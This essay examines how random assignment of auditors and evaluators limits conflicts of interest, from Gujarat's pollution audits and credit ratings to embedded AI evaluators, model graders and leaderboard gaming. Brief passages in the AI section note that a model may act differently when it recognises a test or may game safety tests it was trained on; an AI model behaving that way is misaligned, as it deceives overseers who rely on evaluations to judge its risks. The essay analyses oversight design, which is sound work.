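ICML still collected bids in 2026, but its new rules allow it to reject all the papers of any reviewer who fails in their duties. A penalty this large could deter collusion even if detection remains poor. A reviewer's only paper might have a 27% chance of acceptance, roughly ICLR's rate in 2026. If a deal with a stranger adds 3.2 percentage points but detection means certain rejection, the deal lowers the paper's overall chance of acceptance once the risk of getting caught exceeds about 10%.

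## Assigning auditors who do not depend on the firms they audit

In most audit markets, the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same auditor again. A company that wants a friendly auditor can therefore usually hire one, without the deception an author needs to get a friendly reviewer at a conference. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, while one with a reputation for leniency will attract others. The arrangement also rewards careless work, because an auditor who has agreed on the result with a factory beforehand can skip the measurements and charge less than one who takes them.

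Random assignment prevents the firm from choosing its auditor, but the firm can still offer the auditor a bribe, and the auditor can still save money by inventing figures.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to pay for a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had three safeguards on paper: an audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports.

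*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audit reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants that reported a payment had paid 24,000 on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

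The researchers and the regulator tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A random 233 plants entered the new system and the other 240 stayed in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random each year, giving more plants to audit firms with more certified teams. Each plant had to use the auditor it got.
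2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

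Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The old reports turned out to be largely fiction. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the rechecks put 59% above it. Auditors had placed most plants just under the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good:

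| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants in the old system, 56% of readings were truly within the limit, but auditors reported that 84% were. The new system cut this gap by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported higher pollution for plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

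Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in an independent survey about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% reduction. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system influenced the estimate, and when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

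The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and many of them still exceeded the limit. This fits how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. However, the system did not lead more plants to submit audits. Roughly 30% in each group filed no report in a given year, so a plant with something to hide could skip the audit and risk a penalty.

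### How much of the effect came from random assignment

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecks, because every plant in the new system got all three. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Lenient auditors would keep attracting clients if assignment were not random, and even an independent auditor could not afford to do the work properly without an adequate fee.

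The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Pollution readings reported by auditors in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. Readings in the old system stayed flat. After a year of random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks, auditors were apparently still underreporting pollution, and they became more accurate once their pay depended on accuracy. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so the researchers could not compare them with a random group who had no bonus. Something else that changed at the turn of the year might explain part of the jump.

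Rechecks may also make audits more accurate without random assignment. Audit firms that had recently had a client rechecked then reported more accurately for plants in the old system, where plants still chose and paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues describe this evidence as tentative.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator's leadership approved the changes in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the High Court to agree. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits a plant. Auditors receive a fixed fee. As of 2019, however, officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending someone to repeat the measurements.

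An official at a desk cannot tell whether an auditor took a particular reading, but could look for a suspicious cluster of readings just below the limit. The experiment does not show how well random assignment works with this weaker check.

India has since written random assignment into national rules. The Environment Audit Rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require auditors to be matched with projects by "a random assignment method". But the list of auditors' duties includes audits assigned by the project's own developer, which seems to contradict that requirement. The rules also leave fees to later guidelines. The government can suspend or ban auditors for falsifying data, and auditors may not audit a project if they prepared its environmental impact assessment.

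The National Productivity Council, a government body, has been responsible for the scheme since March 2026. According to its page *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, application forms for auditors would be available "soon", so the pool still had to be built.

### The lottery for credit ratings that never started

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrower normally chooses and pays the agency. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics blamed this arrangement for generous ratings of securities backed by mortgages and other loans. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's team for monitoring existing ratings judged securities more accurately than its team for new business.

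The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to study whether a public or private body should assign credit rating agencies instead. If the SEC found an assignment system necessary or appropriate, it had to use a plan the Senate had passed, unless it found a better one. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) includes the plan's text.

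Under the plan, the issuer of a security would have to request its initial rating from a new board made up mostly of investor representatives. The board would pick a qualified agency by a method such as a lottery or rotation, without considering which agency the issuer preferred. The issuer would still pay, but the fee would have to be reasonable.

The issuer could also buy more ratings from agencies of its choice. If the assigned agency gave a security a low rating, the issuer could publish two higher ones beside it. The issuer would have to say which rating came from the assigned agency, so investors could discount the others. But investors who wanted an excuse to buy the security could still cite the higher ratings.

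One objection is that an agency has little reason to improve its analysis if a lottery sends it work anyway. The plan would have addressed this by giving more assignments to agencies that had performed well. But accuracy is much harder to measure for credit ratings than for pollution. Suppose 1% of an honest agency's top-rated securities default, compared with 2% of a careless agency's. If each rates 100 independent securities, the honest agency will still have at least two defaults 26% of the time. Actual defaults often happen together in a crisis, which makes the comparison even less reliable. They may also take years to appear, whereas the rechecks in Gujarat took about ten days.

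Another objection is that investors might treat an assigned rating as official approval. The plan required every such rating to carry a disclaimer that the government had not evaluated or approved it. The Roundtable, an industry group, argued that the system would create moral hazard because investors would rely on the government's choice and take less care themselves. It also argued that conflicts of interest would move to government or semi-official bodies. That is a fair concern about a board that can adjust each agency's share of the work, though a published formula would leave the board less discretion.

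An agency that cannot be sued for a careless rating has less reason to be careful, but one that can be sued will not want to rate a security it doesn't understand just because a board assigned it the job. The plan let agencies refuse an assignment if they explained why in writing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*, the SEC had already indefinitely suspended the agencies' liability as "experts" for ratings of asset-backed securities, after it appeared that the market for them might shut down.

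The pool was also small, with eight agencies registered to rate asset-backed securities in 2011. The SEC estimated that three of them had produced about 94% of the outstanding ratings. If the board had assigned work according to existing capacity, most of it would have gone to those three. Dividing the work equally would have sent five-eighths of it to the other five, which had produced about 6% of the ratings.

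In December 2012 the SEC's staff recommended more research, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). The SEC held a public discussion of the study in May 2013, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler. The SEC did not create the board, although the provision was still in the US Code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*.

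The SEC's request for comments also described a way to change who controls the payment without assigning rating agencies. Any agency could rate a new security, the issuer would pay into a fund, and the investors who bought the security would decide which agencies received the money. This would reward research that investors found useful. But some investors may hold only highly rated securities, and they might reward generous ratings too.

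### Why rotation alone is not enough

Reforms of financial auditing have mostly limited how long an auditor can stay, rather than taking the choice of auditor away from the company. Duflo and colleagues recall that three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory rotation of auditors when Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress instead created a body to oversee auditors. Since 2016, the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, though member states may allow up to 20 years if the company puts the contract out to tender.

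Rotation gives an auditor less reason to please any one client. But if companies still choose their next auditor, a reputation for leniency still attracts other clients. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors falsified readings on a large scale despite the three-year rule, which suggests that a time limit alone may achieve little. Rotation may still help in financial auditing, where the largest firms have more of a reputation to lose, but Gujarat's experience is a reason to consider who appoints the next auditor as well as when.

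A regulator or stock exchange could appoint the auditor by drawing from a list of qualified firms. A new draw every year would be expensive for a large company, because each new auditor would have to learn its accounts from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest that longer assignments may be better in complex settings.

Longer assignments bring back some of the auditor's dependence on the company. Even an auditor whom the company cannot dismiss may become friendly with its managers, hope for a job there or arrange a bribe that continues from year to year. As with reviewers who trade favours, a corrupt deal is easier to sustain when both sides expect to meet again. If a regulator draws afresh each year from a pool of equally likely auditors, the chance that the same one returns the next year is 3% with 30 auditors and 33% with three.

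A fixed rotation has a different weakness in that the company can prepare for the change. If a strict auditor will leave in December, the company can postpone a doubtful transaction until January. If it knows which firm comes next, it can start offering that firm consulting work. The regulator could instead give the auditor a one-in-three chance of being replaced each year and require a change after six years. An assignment would then last 2.7 years on average, long enough for the auditor to learn the accounts, but the company would rarely know when it was about to end.

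Assigning auditors at random does not stop plants from preparing for a visit. Plants in both of Gujarat's systems knew the audit dates in advance, so they could have run their pollution filters on the day of the visit and switched them off afterwards. An unannounced recheck can catch this, but the difference between the two readings may make an honest auditor look dishonest.

### What random assignment needs to work

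A simple calculation shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an auditor gains *B* from a false report, including bribes and future business, and loses *L* if a recheck exposes it. If the chance of exposure is *r*, lying pays when

*B* > *r* × *L*.

Random assignment mainly reduces what an auditor can gain by being lenient, because the audited firm can no longer promise to hire the auditor again. Rechecks make lenient auditors more likely to be caught, and penalties increase what they lose if they are. Pay also affects that loss, since losing a licence matters less if the work is barely profitable.

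Based on figures from Gujarat, a team that audits 15 textile plants earns about 5,000 rupees from each after costs, or 75,000 a year. If a false report led to a five-year ban, the team would lose 375,000 rupees. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 75,000 rupees, or about $1,500. A factory that might otherwise have its electricity cut off could easily offer a larger bribe. The regulator could respond by rechecking more plants, paying auditors more or adding fines.

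The auditor has to receive the fee regardless of what they report. The audited firm can still supply the money, as long as it pays a fixed amount into a fund it does not control. If it pays the auditor directly, it can delay payment or dispute the bill until the report is more favorable.

The pool must contain enough qualified auditors. If there are only three, a firm may be able to win favor with all of them before the draw. The same problem arises for AI companies that few evaluators are qualified to audit. Adding weak auditors makes the draw less predictable but the reports less useful, so a regulator may have to train and license more people before it starts assigning audits. Conflict-of-interest rules then shrink the pool for each case.

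The people who recheck the audits also need to be independent. Gujarat used colleges licensed to audit a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors for clients. But Duflo and colleagues warn that rechecks might become less effective over time if the colleges began colluding with auditors. A regulator could also choose the rechecking team at random and occasionally send two teams to the same plant.

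Where possible, a regulator should base penalties on many readings, because a factory's emissions change from day to day and an honest auditor's reading will sometimes differ from a recheck. Banning auditors for a single mismatch will remove good ones, but auditors have little reason to fear a recheck if nobody is ever banned. The regulator must also act on the reports it receives. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were mainly those with the most to lose from an accurate reading.

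## Choosing who evaluates AI systems

AI companies choose most of the outsiders who test their models, much as Gujarat's factories used to choose their auditors. These evaluators examine what a model can do, whether it behaves as its developer intends, and how well its safeguards work. Until recently they often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late, though Apollo is itself an evaluator and gains from the argument. A model may cause harm inside the company long before the public can use it, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

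In September 2026, several leading AI companies promised to embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. The companies still choose the evaluators.

### Who got in, and on what terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, so they should not, for example, hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic itself judges who meets these criteria.

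According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories defined in advance, and it decides which passages fall into them.

METR had weaker terms in an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

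The right to redact mattered more in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot check how METR interpreted it, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Who picked the evaluator matters more when readers have to rely on its judgement in this way.

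OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest, resolving disputes and publishing results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives one evaluator's terms in detail:

- OpenAI must approve each staff member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
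- Transluce can request more access during its six weeks at OpenAI, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.
- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace.
- Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

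The last term is a serious limit because risks from internal use are a main reason for embedding evaluators. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but the public will not.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of Apollo's terms. OpenAI may not request a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz considers all four organisations good choices, but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access.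 Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable.

### Dependence without payment

A company's chosen evaluator can still criticize it. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

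These reviews are good evidence that METR is willing to disagree, but weaker evidence about the arrangement as a whole, because a company could choose a less critical evaluator next year. Transluce hopes to follow its pilot with a broader assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, but the details are not final. An evaluator that hopes to assess a company again has a reason to avoid offending it, even if the evaluator is working for free.

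Funding also ties evaluators to AI developers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that personal donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and those from OpenAI employees another 6%. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

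METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should help it survive if it loses one company's goodwill. But funding can't replace access to models, which METR has relied on companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to provide.

Public evaluators can have the same problem. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A government evaluator that needs an invitation depends on the developer for its work, even if its funding is independent.

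### The European Union's routes

The EU's AI Act gives public authorities some power to evaluate a model without being invited. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for AI systems built for sensitive uses.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the provider's documents don't make this clear, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Some may come from the Act's scientific panel, up to 60 specialists whom the Commission selects for their expertise and their independence from AI providers. The panel can also prompt an evaluation by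 warning the Commission about a particular model.

For most "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider checks its own compliance. Some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor called a notified body. The provider can choose any notified body authorised for that work, so it can look for a lenient one. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority assesses it instead.

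| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | OpenAI, request by request |
| Evaluation of a general-purpose model under the AI Act | The Commission | The Commission, within its legal powers |
| Notified body for a biometric system | Usually the provider | The Act sets the rules |

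None of these arrangements requires a draw, but the Commission could easily add one. Suppose 20 members of the scientific panel understand the question and five of them have a conflict of interest. If the Commission drew three of the other 15, each would have a 20% chance of being chosen, so the provider would not know in advance which experts to try to influence. A draw would also protect the Commission from accusations that it picked experts known to dislike a particular company.

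### Proposals for independent audits

Recent proposals focus on what evaluators should check and under what conditions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which builds on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries, recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect the company's decisions. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions of independent evaluations, requires evaluators to have a conflict-of-interest policy.

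California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. The attorney general would have controlled which organisations were in the pool of certifiers, but not which one assessed each developer. If developers can choose among several certifiers, the certifiers have a reason to compete on leniency, just as auditors do.

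Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A proposal on independence would need a rule for who selects the evaluators.

Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a safety test only because its training taught it to game the test. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many questions remain open about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

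Cotra's point matters for assignment because choosing evaluators fairly does little good if they have no reliable way to evaluate AI systems. The choice also matters more when evaluators lack agreed methods, because they have to rely more on their own judgement.

### The case for drawing an evaluator

As in Gujarat, a draw would stop a company from promising an evaluator more work in return for a lenient report. Suppose three organisations could assess a model and one is lenient. A company that knows which one is lenient can choose it every time, while a fair draw would select it a third of the time.

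The most obvious objection is that few organisations are competent to evaluate AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have named only about half a dozen evaluators between them, and these specialise in different things. For instance, SecureBio studies biological risks, while Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model. Only two or three evaluators may be suitable for any one question, and a company could stay on good terms with all of them.

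Conflict-of-interest rules would make the pool smaller still. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A strict rule might bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI, and Transluce from assessing Anthropic because of the donations from Anthropic's employees. Regulators might do better at first to require disclosure of such ties and exclude only evaluators with the most serious ones, because a pool of one would leave no choice.

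Another objection is that embedded evaluators see unreleased models and trade secrets, so each new team is another possible source of leaks. Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators in the pool would therefore need security checks before the draw. A developer should be able to object to an evaluator on specific security grounds, but an outside body should decide on the objection. If the developer could reject evaluators freely, it would effectively choose its own by elimination.

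Like financial auditors, newly assigned evaluators need time to learn a company's systems. If this takes two weeks, a third of a six-week assessment is gone before testing starts. An outside body could therefore draw evaluators to serve terms of a year or two, and do so before the company begins training the models they will assess. As in financial auditing, though, longer terms carry the risk that evaluators become friendly with the company.

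### A second evaluator and a common fund

A cheaper option is to let the company keep the evaluator it chose and have an outside body randomly select a second one to repeat a sample of the work. Suppose a report has 20 findings, and the original evaluator has softened four of them. If the second evaluator rechecks five findings at random, and notices every softened one among them, it has a 72% chance of catching at least one. The company would have to give the second evaluator access only to the material behind those five findings.

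Repeating an AI evaluation is harder than repeating a measurement of factory smoke. EconoTimes cites a warning from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. An AI agent's performance also depends on its harness, the software that connects the model to tools, and a better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The drawn evaluator should therefore start with the same model version, harness and instructions as the original evaluator, because otherwise a disagreement may only reflect the difference in methods. If their results still differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is worth investigating.

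An evaluator drawn by algorithm could be particularly useful where the company has redacted the evidence, because it could read the full version and publish an opinion on whether the hidden material supports the conclusions. Readers would still rely on someone's judgement, but not just the judgement of an evaluator the company chose.

Pooled funding would help with payment. As in Gujarat, a common fund could pay every evaluator at the same rates, with each developer contributing, for example, in proportion to the computing power it uses for training. This would let small nonprofits compete with a large consulting firm. However, it would not change Transluce's position at OpenAI, because Transluce receives no fee and depends on OpenAI for access. People would also have a reason to influence the fund's managers, so the managers should not choose evaluators case by case.

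The most practical first step may be to combine these remedies, with a common fund paying for a few randomly assigned rechecks each year. Companies could agree to this by contract, but a company that expects a bad result can refuse to sign or let the agreement lapse. Lasting protection therefore probably requires a legal right of access like the Commission's.

### Models that grade other models

Developers also use AI models as evaluators, because people cannot read and score millions of answers. A grader model might pick the better of two answers to a question, or mark a single answer as right or wrong. Whoever runs the test usually chooses the grader, and can change it much more easily than they could change a human evaluator.

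*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that graders favour models that resemble them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice questions, which have known answers, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

Graders also favoured unrelated models that behaved like them. Goel and colleagues measured how similarly two models behave, adjusting for the agreement expected when both are accurate. Across all the graders, the correlation between this similarity and the scores they gave averaged 0.84. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, in case similar models scored well because they were better. It was larger for small graders, though still significant for the best.

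A developer can therefore gain by choosing a grader that resembles its own model, even if every answer and every score is published. One defence is to treat similarity as a conflict of interest. The organiser of a test could measure similarity beforehand on other questions, remove the graders most similar to any contestant, and draw from the rest. Excluding only graders from the same company would not be enough, because graders from other companies can also resemble a contestant. The organiser should also fix the grader's version and instructions before seeing any answers, so that it cannot try several and keep the most convenient.

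### Five graders can be worth one and a half

A panel of different graders works well only if they make different mistakes, because one grader's mistakes might then cancel another's.

Suppose *n* graders have errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If the errors were independent, ρ would be zero and the variance would be σ²/*n*. To find how many independent graders would do as well as the real panel, set σ² divided by that number equal to the expression above. The result is the effective panel size:

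*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Five graders with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Correlation of errors | 5 graders | 10 graders | 20 graders | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

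Correlation also makes unanimous verdicts much less convincing. Suppose each of five graders is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time, and only about one unanimous verdict in a thousand is wrong. Now suppose that on 60% of questions all five give the same verdict for a shared reason, and on the rest they judge independently, so that the correlation between any two graders' errors is 0.6. The majority is then right only 86% of the time, and about one unanimous verdict in six is wrong.

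Researchers have found correlations large enough to matter in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel had an effective size of only 2.18 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. On about half of those 51 items, the graders wrongly answered "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of all items.

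*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used 21 graders, some of them models from the same family given different instructions. The average correlation between graders was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, and the whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. By the formula, seven graders from seven families would be worth 2.3, nearly as much with a third as many graders. The full panel still outperformed every individual grader.

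Using different families doesn't completely solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an effective size of 3.51 for ten graders, and finds that differences in family, instruction style or training seed (the random starting point for training) do not simply explain the shared errors. 1,000 votes from such a panel provide only as much evidence as about 350 independent votes, so if someone treats them all as independent, the true margin of error is about 1.7 times what it appears to be.

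Model graders make the same mistakes without any contact, perhaps because they learned from similar data, whereas human judges influence one another by talking. Drawing graders at random prevents a developer from choosing a favourable panel, but it doesn't make the graders' errors independent. The formula also doesn't cover a bias that all the graders share, such as a preference for long answers, because averaging leaves it unchanged. An organiser can look for both problems by having people check a random sample of verdicts, including unanimous ones.

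### Twenty-seven tries at a leaderboard

A developer can also gain by choosing which of its models gets a public score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model.

Singh and colleagues found that a few companies had privately tested many variants of a model before release and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the effect does not depend on their motives. As with repeated filing in court, each attempt is another chance of a lucky result. If each variant has a 10% chance of getting an undeservedly high rating, the chance that at least one of 27 gets one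 is 94%.

The size of the gain depends on how much the ratings vary by chance. If all 27 variants are equally good and the standard deviation of this variation is 10 points, the highest-rated one will score about 20 points above its true level on average. A rival that submitted one equally good model would, on average, score at its true level.

The site's operators replied that any company may submit several variants, so those that submit fewer are not treated unfairly, and that new votes after the release correct a rating that was only lucky. The point about luck is fair, but companies may also be selecting for a real trait, such as a chatty style that visitors like. New votes will then confirm the variant's rating even if it is no better at other tasks. The published variant may also differ from the product. The version of Llama 4 that Meta promoted with a high Arena rating was an experimental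 one tuned for conversation, and the version people could download later ranked much lower.

Singh and colleagues recommend limiting the number of private variants and forbidding companies to withdraw scores after submission. Even without a limit, a public list of every variant tested would let readers see whether a rating of 1,400 came from a single attempt or was the best of 27.
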